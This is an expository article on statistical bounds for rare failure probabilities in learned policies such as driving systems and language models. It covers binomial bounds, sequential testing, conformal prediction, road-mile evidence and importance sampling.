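# Upper and Lower Bounds on the Probability of Rare Failures in Learned Policies

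## What the two bounds say and which decision each supports

A learned policy is a rule that a computer has worked out, from data or by trial and error, for turning what a system observes into what it does or says. In practice the rule is a trained neural network, such as one that steers an automated car or a language model that answers questions. Nobody wrote the rule by hand, so nobody can read it through and confirm that it never fails. Developers test policies instead, and tests of a good policy rarely find failures. A policy that fails once in a million uses will almost certainly pass a thousand tests, but one that fails once in a thousand uses will also pass them all more than a third of the time.

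Testers often cannot measure a good policy's failure rate directly, but they can still bound it. An upper bound is a number that the rate does not exceed, and a lower bound is a number that it does not fall below. Only an upper bound can justify releasing a policy, and only a lower bound can justify rejecting it.

### The failure probability

A run is one complete trial of the policy, such as one simulated drive or one sampled response. Conditions vary between runs, so a tester has to state their distribution, meaning which conditions can occur and how often. The tester also has to state which outcomes count as failure. The failure probability, p, is the chance that one run drawn from that distribution ends in failure.

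For a driving example, Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, simulate a car that follows another car for 60 seconds. Every four seconds the simulator draws a random action for the lead car, 15 draws in all, and the run fails if the gap between the cars drops below zero. Here p is the chance that the 15 draws lead to a crash. (The following car in their simulation obeys a fixed formula, not a trained network, but the definition carries over unchanged.)

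The language-model version has the same structure. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) hold one prompt fixed and let the model sample a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A checker, which they call an oracle, labels the response harmful or harmless. The only randomness is in the model's sampling, so p is the probability that this prompt produces a harmful response. Calculating p exactly by listing every possible response and adding up the probabilities of the harmful ones is possible in principle, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and responses of 128 tokens, the list would have 10^640 entries.

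A failure probability means little unless the distribution it was measured on is stated. In one example from Nazeri and colleagues, the same model and prompt produced no harmful samples at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0, where temperature controls how random the sampling is. The definition of failure matters as much. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test procedure for control policies whose internals a buyer cannot inspect, and it counts a run as failed if the policy breaks a safety limit or does not complete its task. If only safety violations counted, a policy could avoid recording any failures by ending every run immediately.

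### Certify, reject or undecided

The threshold, τ, is the largest failure probability that the decision-maker will accept. When failures are rare, comparing an estimate of p with τ is an unreliable way to tell whether p exceeds τ. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) points out that an estimated failure rate of 0.003 does not settle whether a program exceeds a limit of 0.001. Suppose the estimate came from three failures in 1,000 runs. A program whose true failure rate is exactly 0.001 will fail three or more times in 1,000 runs about 8% of the time, so the estimate may reflect bad luck.

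Bounds allow a firmer comparison. Write U for the upper bound on p and L for the lower bound. The rule is then:

- If U is below τ, certify the policy.
- If L is above τ, reject it.
- Otherwise the case is undecided.

Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, use the same rule for language models and sort prompts into "safe", "risky" and "open".

A low L does not justify certifying a policy. Zero is a valid lower bound even for a policy that fails on every run, so a low L may only mean that little effort went into finding failures. Likewise, a high U does not justify rejecting a policy, because 1 is a valid upper bound even for one that never fails. Developers can use L as a quick screen, dropping candidates early when L rises above τ, but passing the screen is not grounds for certification.

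Nazeri and colleagues, for example, gave a small open-weight model a harmful request at temperature 1.0, with a budget of 1,000 generated tokens. Ordinary sampling found no harmful responses and gave U = 0.052. A directed search found some and gave L of about 4 × 10⁻⁷. The bounds differ by a factor of more than 100,000, and a threshold of τ = 0.001 falls between them, so the case is undecided. Nazeri and colleagues conclude from the harmful samples that the model "cannot be certified for safety". That follows if the model must never produce a harmful response (τ = 0). At τ = 0.001, the harmful samples don't rule out certification, because L is far below the threshold, but the model still can't be certified on this evidence because U is above it.

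Arief and colleagues consider the upper bound more important for assessing risk, and use the lower bound mainly to show how loose the upper bound might be. That seems right for someone deciding whether to release a policy. But for a developer with a dozen candidates and a small budget, a lower bound that rules out half of them is useful in itself.

Undecided cases are common, even with a loose threshold and good tools. Wadhwa and colleagues tested five language models on 300 code-completion prompts each, with a threshold of 10% on the probability of insecure code. Between 120 and 161 of the 300 prompts remained undecided, depending on the model.

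Suppose a team has L = 0.00001 and U = 0.01 for a policy, and the limit τ is 0.001. The decision is "undecided" because τ lies between the bounds. The true p might be 0.00002, one-fiftieth of the limit, or 0.008, eight times the limit. Over a million runs, the expected number of failures could be anywhere from 10 to 10,000, and the limit is 1,000.

More work on either bound might settle the decision. To certify, the team must lower U by more than a factor of ten, for instance with more failure-free test runs (how many depends on the counting method). To reject, it must raise L by more than a factor of 100, for instance by finding more failures and establishing how probable they are. A valid bound can't cross p, so the team can certify only if p is below τ and reject only if p is above it. The team doesn't know which is the case, so the smaller factor doesn't by itself make certification more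 likely to succeed.

If a policy's failure probability p is almost equal to the threshold τ, testers may be unable to show whether p is above or below τ. *Statistical Model Checking*, a 2010 overview, describes the usual remedy, which is to define an "indifference region" around τ where testers accept either answer. The narrower the region, the more runs the test needs.

### Confidence bounds and sound bounds

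Nazeri and colleagues report two different kinds of bound for their model. Their U is a confidence bound, computed from random samples. Because those samples can be unrepresentative, a tester can require only that the procedure err with probability at most δ, which is 0.05 for a 95% confidence bound.

Their L is a sound bound, meaning it follows by proof from a stated model and has no sampling error. A language model assigns a computable probability to each response. If one harmful response has probability 3 × 10⁻⁷ and a different one has probability 1 × 10⁻⁷, then p is at least 4 × 10⁻⁷, regardless of how the searcher found them. *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (Xue, Ong and colleagues, 2025) derives sound bounds for physical systems from equations for how the system moves and a known distribution of disturbances.

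The bounds of Wadhwa and colleagues are sound only for particular weights and prompts, at temperature 1, up to a maximum response length, and relative to an oracle's labels. If the oracle misses a kind of harm, the proof doesn't cover it. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) uses "sound" differently, to describe a statistical procedure that errs no more often than its stated confidence allows. In the vocabulary of Nazeri and colleagues, that is a confidence bound that holds at its stated confidence. This is worth checking, since Budde and colleagues found that many existing tools don't meet this standard.

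A point estimate is a single best guess at p, with no such guarantee. Arief and colleagues show that some rare-event estimators can fall well below the true value even when their own error measures look fine.

People also confuse δ with τ. GS and colleagues use δ to set the confidence level, which accounts for uncertainty from limited testing, and τ for the threshold of risk the user will tolerate. Suppose a vendor reports U = 0.02 at 99.9% confidence. This is strong evidence that the failure rate is at most 2%, but someone who reads it as "99.9% safe" understates the permitted failure rate by a factor of twenty.

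As Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) explain in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, the 95% describes the procedure that produces the bounds. If testers repeated the whole exercise many times, with fresh samples each time, at least 95% of the resulting bounds would be correct. Any single bound either is correct or isn't, so it is a mistake to say that a bound already computed has a 95% chance of being correct. Jerzy Neyman, the statistician who developed the theory in the 1930s, considered whether the probability also applies to an interval already in hand and wrote that the answer was "obviously in the negative".

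Morey and colleagues make the point with a deliberately silly interval, and a similar example works for failure bounds. Suppose a procedure ignores the policy and rolls a twenty-sided die, reporting U = 0 if the die shows 1 and U = 1 otherwise. For any p above zero, the bound is wrong one time in twenty, so this is a valid 95% procedure. Yet whenever the die shows 1, the reported bound is certainly wrong. Real procedures use the data and are far more informative, but nobody could infer that from the 95% alone.

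To calculate the probability that p is below τ for this particular policy, a tester also needs a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value of p was before the test. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* stresses that the 95% holds only if every assumption behind the calculation is true. For test runs, those assumptions typically include independent draws from the stated distribution and correct failure labels.

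Experts make these mistakes too. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found persistent misreadings in every group, including statisticians and people who teach research methods.

### When the names reverse

Many papers bound the probability of safety, 1 − p, instead of the probability of failure, p. An upper bound on failure then becomes a lower bound on safety. Xue and colleagues therefore describe the lower bound on safety as the conservative guarantee and the upper bound as a guard against optimism. These roles are reversed for bounds on failure.

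To convert, subtract from 1 and switch "upper" with "lower". A proof that a policy is safe with probability at least 0.999 is a proof that it fails with probability at most 0.001. For a threshold of τ = 0.001, the two vocabularies line up like this:

| Decision | In terms of failure | In terms of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Certify | upper bound below 0.001 | lower bound above 0.999 |
| Reject | lower bound above 0.001 | upper bound below 0.999 |

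The threshold also needs converting. Wadhwa and colleagues bound the probability of an acceptable response, so their threshold of 0.9 corresponds to a failure probability of 0.1.

### The two errors

A decision based on bounds can mistakenly certify a policy whose p is above τ (false certification) or reject one whose p is at or below τ (false rejection).

Each bound controls one of these errors. If p is above τ and the tester certifies anyway, then U was below τ and therefore below p, so U was wrong. With a valid confidence procedure, that happens with probability at most δ. By the same argument, a false rejection requires L to be wrong, which cannot happen if L is a sound bound and its model is right. When both ends are confidence bounds and the tester wants them to hold together, the tester has to split δ between them, and Nazeri and colleagues assign half to each end of their sampling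 interval. The guarantee also assumes one policy and one test, so it weakens if the tester tries many candidates and keeps whichever passes.

The errors are rarely equally serious. *Confidence-based Reasoning in Stochastic Constraint Programming* (2011) gives the example of aerospace engineers, who would rather scrap a working circuit than fly a broken one, because the first mistake adds to the budget and the second could end the mission.

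With a learned policy, the two errors also tend to harm different people. The developer loses work and time to a false rejection, while a false certification harms passengers, pedestrians and users, most of whom had no say in τ or δ. But a false rejection can also harm other road users. Arief and colleagues describe the aim of validating self-driving cars as getting below the human accident rate, roughly 1.5 per 100 million miles. Rejecting a car that would have achieved this leaves human drivers in its place, which exposes other road users to a higher risk of accidents.

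The undecided outcome makes it possible to limit both errors at once. *Error control for probabilistic model checking* (2006) introduced a statistical method that bounds the chance of error under any circumstances by sometimes reporting "undecided". Earlier statistical methods could do so only when p lay outside the indifference region.

Someone still has to choose what happens to an undecided policy. GS and colleagues allow deployment only if U is at or below τ, so undecided policies stay out of use along with rejected ones, and the developer bears the burden of insufficient evidence. A rule that released every policy not yet rejected would shift that burden to the public, and δ would no longer limit how often unsafe policies are deployed.

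## Bounds from counting failures in test runs

The most direct way to bound a failure probability is to run the policy many times and count the failures. The tester needs only n independent runs drawn from the stated distribution, each correctly labeled as a failure or a success, and doesn't need access to the policy's internals or a model of its surroundings. A method published by Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson in 1934 then gives upper and lower bounds from n and the number of failures, k.

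### The exact binomial bounds

Suppose a tester sees k failures in n runs. The upper bound U is the largest failure probability at which k or fewer failures would occur with probability at least δ. The lower bound L is the smallest failure probability at which k or more failures would occur with probability at least δ.

If each run fails with probability q, the chance of exactly j failures in n runs is C(n, j) qʲ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ʲ, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j runs fail. So U is the value of q at which the sum of these terms from j = 0 to k is δ, and L is the value at which the sum from j = k to n is δ.

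With no failures, the first sum has a single term, (1 − U)ⁿ. Setting it equal to δ gives U = 1 − δ^(1/n). At 95% confidence, this is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. L is zero because runs without failures can't rule out a policy that never fails.

With one failure, L solves 1 − (1 − L)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives about 0.051/n, and U is about 4.7/n. The two bounds are then a factor of more than 90 apart, and they approach each other only slowly as failures accumulate:

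| Failures in n runs | L (95%) | U (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.0/n |
| 1 | 0.051/n | 4.7/n |
| 2 | 0.36/n | 6.3/n |
| 5 | 2.0/n | 10.5/n |
| 10 | 5.4/n | 17.0/n |

These are one-sided bounds, each with its own 5% chance of error, and the approximations hold when n is much larger than k.

Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2024), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, give a short proof that U falls below the true failure probability p with probability at most δ. This happens only if the failure count k is so small that a policy with failure probability p would produce k or fewer failures with probability less than δ. The probability of observing any such count is therefore less than δ. The proof works for any p, so the tester doesn't need to know anything about p in advance.

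Several popular alternatives lack this guarantee. The textbook (Wald) interval is the observed failure rate plus or minus a multiple of its estimated standard error. If no run fails, the rate and the standard error are both zero, so the interval runs from 0 to 0 however many runs were done. Other methods are valid but give looser bounds than necessary. Vincent and colleagues also give a bound on the average of any cost with a known maximum, which for a pass/fail test with no failures in n runs is √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). After 30,000 runs without a failure, this bound is 0.007, while the exact binomial bound is 0.0001.

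Vincent and colleagues tested the binomial bound on a simulated four-legged robot that started each run from a slightly different position and failed if its body left a set range of heights. They estimated the true failure rate from 10,000 runs. Then they computed the bound U for each of 1,000 fresh batches of 100 runs, with δ = 0.2. At least 80% of the bounds were above the true rate, as the theorem requires.

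They also used U to accept or reject 20 policies, with a limit of 30% on the failure probability and only ten runs per decision. Over 1,000 repetitions for each policy, they accepted the unsafe ones less than 20% of the time. With ten runs, the rule accepts a policy that fails at most once, so a policy exactly at the 30% limit would pass about 15% of the time. The exact method is often a little stricter than its stated δ because k can only be a whole number.

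None of these failures was rare. The proof also covers rare failures, but an experiment like this one could hardly confirm the guarantee for them, because at p = 0.0001, 10,000 runs would contain one failure on average. The guarantee applies to the simulator and extends to the real robot only if the two match.

### What it costs to certify and to reject

Suppose the threshold is τ = 0.0001, or one failure in 10,000 runs, and the bounds are one-sided at 95%. A tester who sees no failures can certify the policy once U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) falls below τ, which takes 29,956 runs.

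Rejecting a policy can take far fewer runs than accepting one. One failure in n runs gives L ≈ 0.0513/n, which is above 0.0001 when n is 512 or less. So a tester can set the number of runs at 512 in advance and reject the policy on any failure. A policy with p = 0.01 will fail at least once in 512 runs about 99.4% of the time. Rejecting such a policy takes about 100 runs on average, because the tester can stop at the first failure, after which later runs can't change the decision. The test rejects a policy exactly at the threshold about 5% of the time, which is the error rate the tester agreed to.

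Certification therefore takes about 58 times as many runs as this screen. The ratio, ln(0.05)/ln(0.95), is the same for any small τ.

Passing the screen is only weak evidence that p is below the threshold, though. After 512 runs without a failure, U is still 0.0058, which is 58 times the threshold. A policy with p = 0.001, ten times the threshold, passes about 60% of the time.

Conversely, the certification test rejects many good policies. The chance of 29,956 clean runs is about 22% if p = 0.00005, half the permitted rate, and 74% if p is a tenth of the permitted rate. To pass 95% of the time, a policy needs a failure probability about 58 times lower than the permitted rate.

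A tester can reject fewer good policies by planning a longer test that allows some failures. Each row of this table is a separate plan, chosen before testing starts, that keeps the chance of false certification at 5% or less.

| Failures allowed | Runs needed | Chance that a policy with p = 0.00005 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,956 | 22% |
| 1 | about 47,400 | 31% |
| 5 | about 105,000 | 57% |
| 17 | about 255,000 | 90% |

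Rejecting a policy also takes many more runs when p is close to the threshold. If p is 0.0002, twice the limit, the 512-run screen rejects the policy only about 10% of the time. To reject it 90% of the time, with the same 5% risk of wrongly rejecting a policy at the threshold, a tester needs about 124,000 runs and must reject on 19 or more failures. A policy only 10% above the limit requires about nine million runs. Close to the threshold, the number of runs needed grows with the inverse square of the distance between p and τ, whether p is above or below τ.

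So the cheap rejection is available only for policies that are far too dangerous.

### Stopping when the result looks good

All of these figures assume that the tester fixes the number of runs in advance. Suppose a team plans to collect 29,956 clean runs but sees one failure. If it then uses the table to extend the test to 47,400 runs, planning to certify if there are no more failures and to extend again if there is a second, it no longer meets this assumption.

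Each calculation is correct for its own sample size, but each extension gives an unsafe policy another chance to pass. For a policy just above the threshold, the chance of false certification is 5% with the original plan, 7.6% with one extension, and nearly 11% with three. If the team keeps extending the test indefinitely, a policy exactly at the threshold will eventually pass. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) states the general rule that an ordinary confidence interval is valid only at a sample size chosen before anyone sees the data.

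The same problem can arise with rejection. Suppose a tester finishes the 512 planned runs without a failure but keeps testing, still planning to reject on any failure. By 5,000 runs, the chance of rejecting a policy exactly at the threshold rises from 5% to 39%.

The simplest repair is to divide δ among the looks at the data. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) does this for every possible sample size, with shares that add up to no more than δ. A team that expects only a few looks can use larger shares. It might use half of its 5% on the first look, which then requires about 36,900 runs without a failure. If there has been one failure by then, it can use another 1.25% on a second look, which requires no more than that one failure in about 63,800 total runs. This leaves 1.25% for any later looks.

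A more flexible fix is to keep a running score, as a gambler would when betting against the claim that the policy is unsafe. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes the general theory, which applies to failure counts as follows.

1. The tester picks a failure probability a, below τ, that the policy might plausibly achieve, and starts with a score of 1.
2. Each clean run multiplies the score by (1 − a)/(1 − τ), which is slightly more than 1.
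3. Each failure multiplies it by a/τ, which is less than 1.
4. The tester certifies the policy if the score ever reaches 1/δ, which is 20 for 95% confidence.

If p equals τ, the gains and losses balance, so the expected score stays at 1 however long the test runs. Because the score also can't go negative, it has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20. If p is above τ, that chance is even smaller. The tester can therefore check the score after every run and stop at any time, and the chance of false certification remains at most 5%.

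The choice of a determines how much a failure lowers the score. With a = 0, the score reaches 20 after 29,956 clean runs, as in the fixed test, but a single failure sets it to zero permanently. With a = 0.00005, the score takes about 59,900 clean runs to reach 20, twice as many, but a failure only halves it, and about 13,900 more clean runs make up the loss.

This test suits a policy whose p is 0.00005. Such a policy will eventually pass, after about 195,000 runs on average, whereas it would fail the fixed test of 255,000 runs one time in ten. The number of runs needed varies widely, however, and a policy with p above about 0.00007 may never reach 20, so in practice a team also needs a point at which to stop testing.

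The tester can run the same kind of bet against every candidate value of p at once, and at each moment keep the values whose score is still below 1/δ. This gives a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain p at the same time with probability at least 1 − δ. These intervals are wider than the usual fixed-sample ones, but in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018), one such sequence stayed within twice their width while the sample grew by a factor of 100,000. That comparison used the standard large-sample approximation, which is poor when failures are very few, so the factor of two is only a rough guide here.

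Robotics researchers have begun to adopt these methods because each run on a real robot takes a person's time. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) uses a sequential test to compare two policies, whereas earlier methods required a fixed batch of trials to finish before comparing them. *AnyRank* (2026) extends the approach to ranking several policies.

### Why conformal prediction is a poor substitute

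Some engineers have tried to bound failure probabilities with conformal prediction, which was designed for a different purpose. It turns a predictor's single answers into sets of answers large enough to contain the true answer with a stated probability. Engineers label each test run "safe" or "unsafe" and use the method to produce a set that is likely to contain the next run's label. A set containing only "safe" does not by itself show that the policy rarely fails.

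*On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals* (Coppola and Mazo, 2025) shows that this doesn't follow, using a test of two runs. In the example, the method returns both labels if both runs fail, and only "safe" otherwise. One version of the theorem then guarantees that, in at least 81% of such tests, the returned set has at least a 10% chance of containing the next label.

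Suppose a policy fails 95% of the time. In about 90% of tests, both runs fail and the method returns both labels, which is correct but useless. In the other 10%, it returns only "safe", which has a 5% chance of being right. The theorem still holds, because the useless answers alone make the method correct in about 90% of tests, more than the guaranteed 81%. But an engineer who sees "safe" for this policy and concludes with 81% confidence that p is at most 0.9 will be wrong every time, because p is 0.95.

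Coppola and Mazo include Vincent and colleagues among those who made this mistake, and dispute their remark that conformal prediction reduces to the Clopper-Pearson bound when outcomes are pass or fail. But Vincent and colleagues prove their failure bound directly from the binomial distribution, so it holds even if the remark is wrong.

Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026) point out in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* that conformal prediction needs its error rate set in advance, while the number of failures is known only afterwards. They get a valid bound by making the guarantee hold for all n + 1 possible failure counts at once. This requires dividing δ by n + 1, which loosens the bound.

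Dietrich and colleagues compared the two approaches on a chaotic oscillator, counting a run as a failure if it ended outside the region they had predicted for it. With 1,500 test runs, the binomial bound averaged 0.0226 and the conformal bound 0.0280. With 15,000 runs, the averages were 0.0073 and 0.0084. The difference can be much larger in a certification test. By their formula, certifying at τ = 0.0001 with 95% confidence would take about 149,000 runs without a failure using the conformal approach, compared with 29,956 using the binomial one. They recommend the binomial calculation on fresh runs for anyone who wants a tight bound with few assumptions, and there seems to be little reason to do otherwise when the only question is how often a policy fails.

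### Counting road miles

The rule of three requires impractically long tests when the threshold is very low. Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued in 1993 that testing could not establish the reliability demanded of life-critical software. To show that a failure rate is below one in a billion hours, a tester would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

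Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied similar reasoning to driverless cars in 2016. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) goes through their figures. If each mile is a run and each death is a failure, American drivers' failure probability in 2013 was about 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are at least as safe. If they are truly 20% safer than human drivers, some deaths are still to be expected during testing, and it would take about five billion miles to show that they are safer.

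When Zhao and colleagues wrote, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had driven just over 20 million autonomous miles on public roads. Waymo (2026) now reports 270 million, and Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* gives the exact figure as 271.3 million fully driverless miles up to the end of June 2026, 50 million of them in the last three months. Kalra and Paddock's argument requires almost exactly this distance, provided that there were no deaths.

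According to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, federal records for June 2025 to May 2026 include one death in a crash involving a Waymo. A motorcyclist ran into the back of the car, fell into the road and was hit by another vehicle. This death is counted against Waymo because the human death rate also includes deaths that were someone else's fault.

If that was the only death, the 95% bounds are L = 0.02 and U = 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles. The human rate of 1.09 lies between them, so they don't show whether the fleet's rate is higher or lower. One death raises the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million. The fleet could cover that within a year at its present pace, but the five billion miles would take more than 20 years.

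Counting works far better for more common kinds of harm. Clubic reports that Waymo's cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a difference of 55 crashes. That implies about 58 expected crashes and 3 actual ones. The 95% upper bound for a count of 3 is 7.8, less than a seventh of the human figure. However, this treats the 58 as exact, when it depends on how Waymo estimates crashes by human drivers. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) also reports some critics' argument that the average human driver's car may be old and lack automatic emergency braking, so part of the difference may come from the brakes rather than the driving software.

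All these miles also come from city streets, so they provide no bound for other roads. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that Waymo paused driverless freeway rides across the country in November 2026, after incidents in construction zones led California regulators to intervene.

### Adding evidence from before the test

The binomial bounds do not use anything the developer knew before testing, such as simulation results or proofs about a backup braking system. Bayesian methods can use this evidence, but they normally require a complete prior distribution for p. When the data contain few or no failures, the result depends heavily on details of the prior that nobody can justify.

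Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, which requires only a partial description of the prior. The assessor states a target failure probability, a degree of confidence that the policy already meets it, and a lower limit on the failure probability of any real system. Many priors fit this description, and the method uses whichever one gives the least favourable result.

In the main example, an assessor is 90% confident that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers. When no deaths occur, the worst prior that fits this belief puts 90% of the probability on a death rate exactly 100 times lower than the human rate and the other 10% just above the human rate. The odds that the car is safe enough therefore start at 9 to 1, and they must reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence. Each mile without a death is slightly more likely at the lower rate than at the higher one, so the odds improve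 with distance. They reach 19 to 1 after 69 million miles, about a quarter of the 275 million that the standard method requires. If the assessor is only 10% confident at the start, the odds start at 1 to 9 and the requirement rises to 476 million miles.

The reduction in required miles therefore comes almost entirely from the assessor's initial confidence, because the road test only has to double the odds. Zhao and colleagues suggest that an assessor could support the 90% figure with evidence about simple, separately verified safety systems and the record of similar designs. Someone who doubts that evidence has little reason to accept that 69 million miles is enough.

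If a single death occurs, the confident assessor's requirement under the formula of Zhao and colleagues rises from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, well above the 435 million of the binomial method. The assessor never specified how the 90% was spread below the target, so the worst case puts all of it at the floor, which Zhao and colleagues set at one death in 10¹⁵ miles. A death would be almost impossible for a car that safe, so one death is strong evidence that the car misses the target. This is a very pessimistic reading, and an assessor who could justify a higher floor would need fewer miles.

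Prior evidence can also help when the software changes. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) holds that a test supports a reliability claim only for the version of the software tested on the road, so a developer would have to start again after every update. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much evidence an assessor can carry over if the old version has driven 69 million miles without a failure. An assessor who is certain that the new version is no worse needs no further miles. One who is 99% sure needs about 19 million, and one who is 80% sure needs about 170 million. The last figure is more than the old version needed, because the assessor had 90% confidence that the old version met its target and has a weaker belief about the new one.

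It isn't always obvious which assumptions are cautious. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that decides whether to override a car's planned move. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a real danger, and an incomplete log may record a failure without recording which kind it was. Salako and Muhammad find that even when an assessor tries to use such a log conservatively, the resulting claim can be dangerously optimistic.

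## Estimates from sampling that favours failures

Counting failures is slow because nearly every run of a good policy succeeds. Testers who can choose the conditions of each run, as in a simulator, can instead run the policy mostly under conditions where it is likely to fail, then correct for this in the calculation. This can reduce the number of runs by a factor of thousands. However, the result is only an estimate of p, and it can be far too low without any visible sign of error.

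### Importance sampling

Suppose a single number, X, describes the crosswind in a simulated drive. X has a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and the policy fails whenever X is 4 or more. The failure probability is then about 0.0000317, so a tester who draws X at random waits about 31,600 runs for each failure. Importance sampling produces failures much faster:

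1. The tester picks a proposal distribution, which makes failures more common. A bell curve of the same width centred on 4 will do, because half of its draws are 4 or more.
2. The tester draws values of X from the proposal and runs the policy on each.
3. For each failure, the tester computes a likelihood ratio, which is the density of that X under the original distribution divided by its density under the proposal. Here the ratio is e^(8 − 4X), or about 0.00034 at X = 4 and 0.000006 at X = 5.
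4. The tester adds up the ratios of the failed runs and divides by the total number of runs, including the successful ones.

Let f(x) be the original density, g(x) be the proposal's density, and h(x) be 1 if x is a failure and 0 otherwise. The estimate from n runs is (1/n) Σ h(xᵢ) f(xᵢ)/g(xᵢ).

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that it equals p on average, as long as g(x) is above zero wherever the policy can fail. A failing condition x is sampled with density g(x) and adds f(x)/g(x) each time, so its average contribution is g(x) × f(x)/g(x) = f(x), which is its share of p.

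Arief and colleagues compare proposals by their relative error, which they define as the variance of one run's output divided by the square of its mean. For plain sampling, the relative error is (1 − p)/p, or about 31,600 in the crosswind example. With the proposal centred on 4, it is about 4.5. The number of runs needed for a given accuracy is proportional to the relative error, so this proposal cuts the runs needed by a factor of about 7,000. After 1,000 runs with it, the estimate is typically within 7% of p, whereas 1,000 plain runs would produce no failures 97% of the time.

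The ideal proposal is the original distribution restricted to the conditions that cause failure. Every run would then fail, every likelihood ratio would equal p, and a single run would give p exactly. But testers would need to know which conditions cause failure and how probable they are to build this proposal, so they have to approximate it.

### A missed failure region

Suppose the same policy also fails in strong wind from the other side, whenever X is −3 or less. The tester doesn't know this and keeps the proposal centred on 4. The true failure probability is about 0.00138, and the new region accounts for 98% of it. But the proposal produces a value of −3 or less only about once in 780 billion runs. The estimate therefore settles near 0.000032, as before, while the true probability is more than 43 times higher.

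The true relative error has risen to about 4 × 10¹², billions of times worse than plain sampling, but the tester can't detect this from the runs at hand. All the failures in those runs are near 4, so the calculated relative error is still about 4.5. After 10,000 runs, the usual formula (the estimated failure probability plus 1.645 standard errors) gives a "95% upper limit" of 0.000033. With a threshold of τ = 0.0001, the tester would certify a policy that fails almost 14 times as often as τ allows. The crude screen of 512 plain runs would have rejected it about half the time.

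The estimate is still unbiased. The proposal lands in the missed region once in 780 billion runs, and the likelihood ratio there is at least 485 million. Those values raise the average to the correct value, but only over far more runs than anyone will ever make.

Arief and colleagues prove a theorem for a policy that fails when X is at least γ or at most −kγ, with k between 0 and 3, and a tester who samples around γ. The crosswind example is the case where γ = 4 and k = 0.75. As γ grows, the true relative error grows exponentially. But if the number of runs grows only polynomially, the estimate concentrates around the probability that X is at least γ, and the measured relative error stays moderate. The underestimate is severe when k is below 1, because the missed region is then more probable than the sampled one.

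No margin added to the estimate makes it safe without some assumption about where the failures are. Both densities have to add up to 1, so a proposal that visits some conditions more often than the original distribution must visit others less often. If the policy fails in those other conditions, n runs from the proposal are no more likely to reveal the failures than n plain runs. Without an assumption that rules such failures out, n runs therefore can't support an upper bound below about 3/n, the same limit as for counting. Arief and colleagues' remedy, which encloses the failure region, relies on an assumption about the region's shape.

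Drawing some of the runs from the original distribution helps, but only partly. If 10% of the runs come from it, no likelihood ratio can exceed 10. In a test of 10,000 runs, about 1,000 come from the original distribution, and there is about a 74% chance that at least one of them lands in the missed region. The tester would notice that run, because its ratio would be near 10 while the others are below 0.001. In the remaining 26% of tests, the estimate is as misleading as before.

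Likelihood ratios can't be negative, so Markov's inequality limits how often an unbiased estimate can be far above p. No such limit exists for estimates far below p, so these estimates are more useful for lower bounds than for upper bounds.

### Searching for a proposal

With a real policy, testers have to find the failures before they can sample around them. One standard way is the cross-entropy method, in which the tester chooses a family of proposals, such as bell curves with an adjustable centre, and looks for the one closest to the ideal proposal. For bell curves of fixed width, the best centre is the average position of the failures, weighted by their likelihood ratios.

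At first there are no failures to average, so the tester starts with an easier target. In the crosswind example, the tester could take the top 10% of ordinary draws, those above about 1.3, and move the centre to their average, about 1.75. The top 10% of draws from this new curve are above 3, and their weighted average is about 3.3. With the centre there, values above 4 are common, and one more step moves it to about 4.2. The search takes only a few rounds, but as the centre moves towards 4, it also moves away from −3.

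Adaptive multilevel splitting works without a proposal distribution. It breaks one very rare event into a chain of more common ones. If a tenth of all runs reach a first danger level, a tenth of those reach a second, and so on for five levels, the last of which is failure, then p is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. The procedure is as follows:

1. The tester draws a population of random conditions, runs the policy on each, and scores how close each run came to failing.
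2. The tester sets a level that only a fixed share of the runs reach, and discards the others.
3. The tester refills the population with copies of the survivors, then changes each copy through many small random moves, rejecting any move that takes it back below the level. A standard acceptance rule keeps the population representative of the original distribution above that level.
4. The tester repeats this with higher levels until the level is failure itself, then multiplies the shares together.

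All later members of the population descend from the early survivors. If those survivors cluster near one failure region, small moves may never carry their copies to another region.

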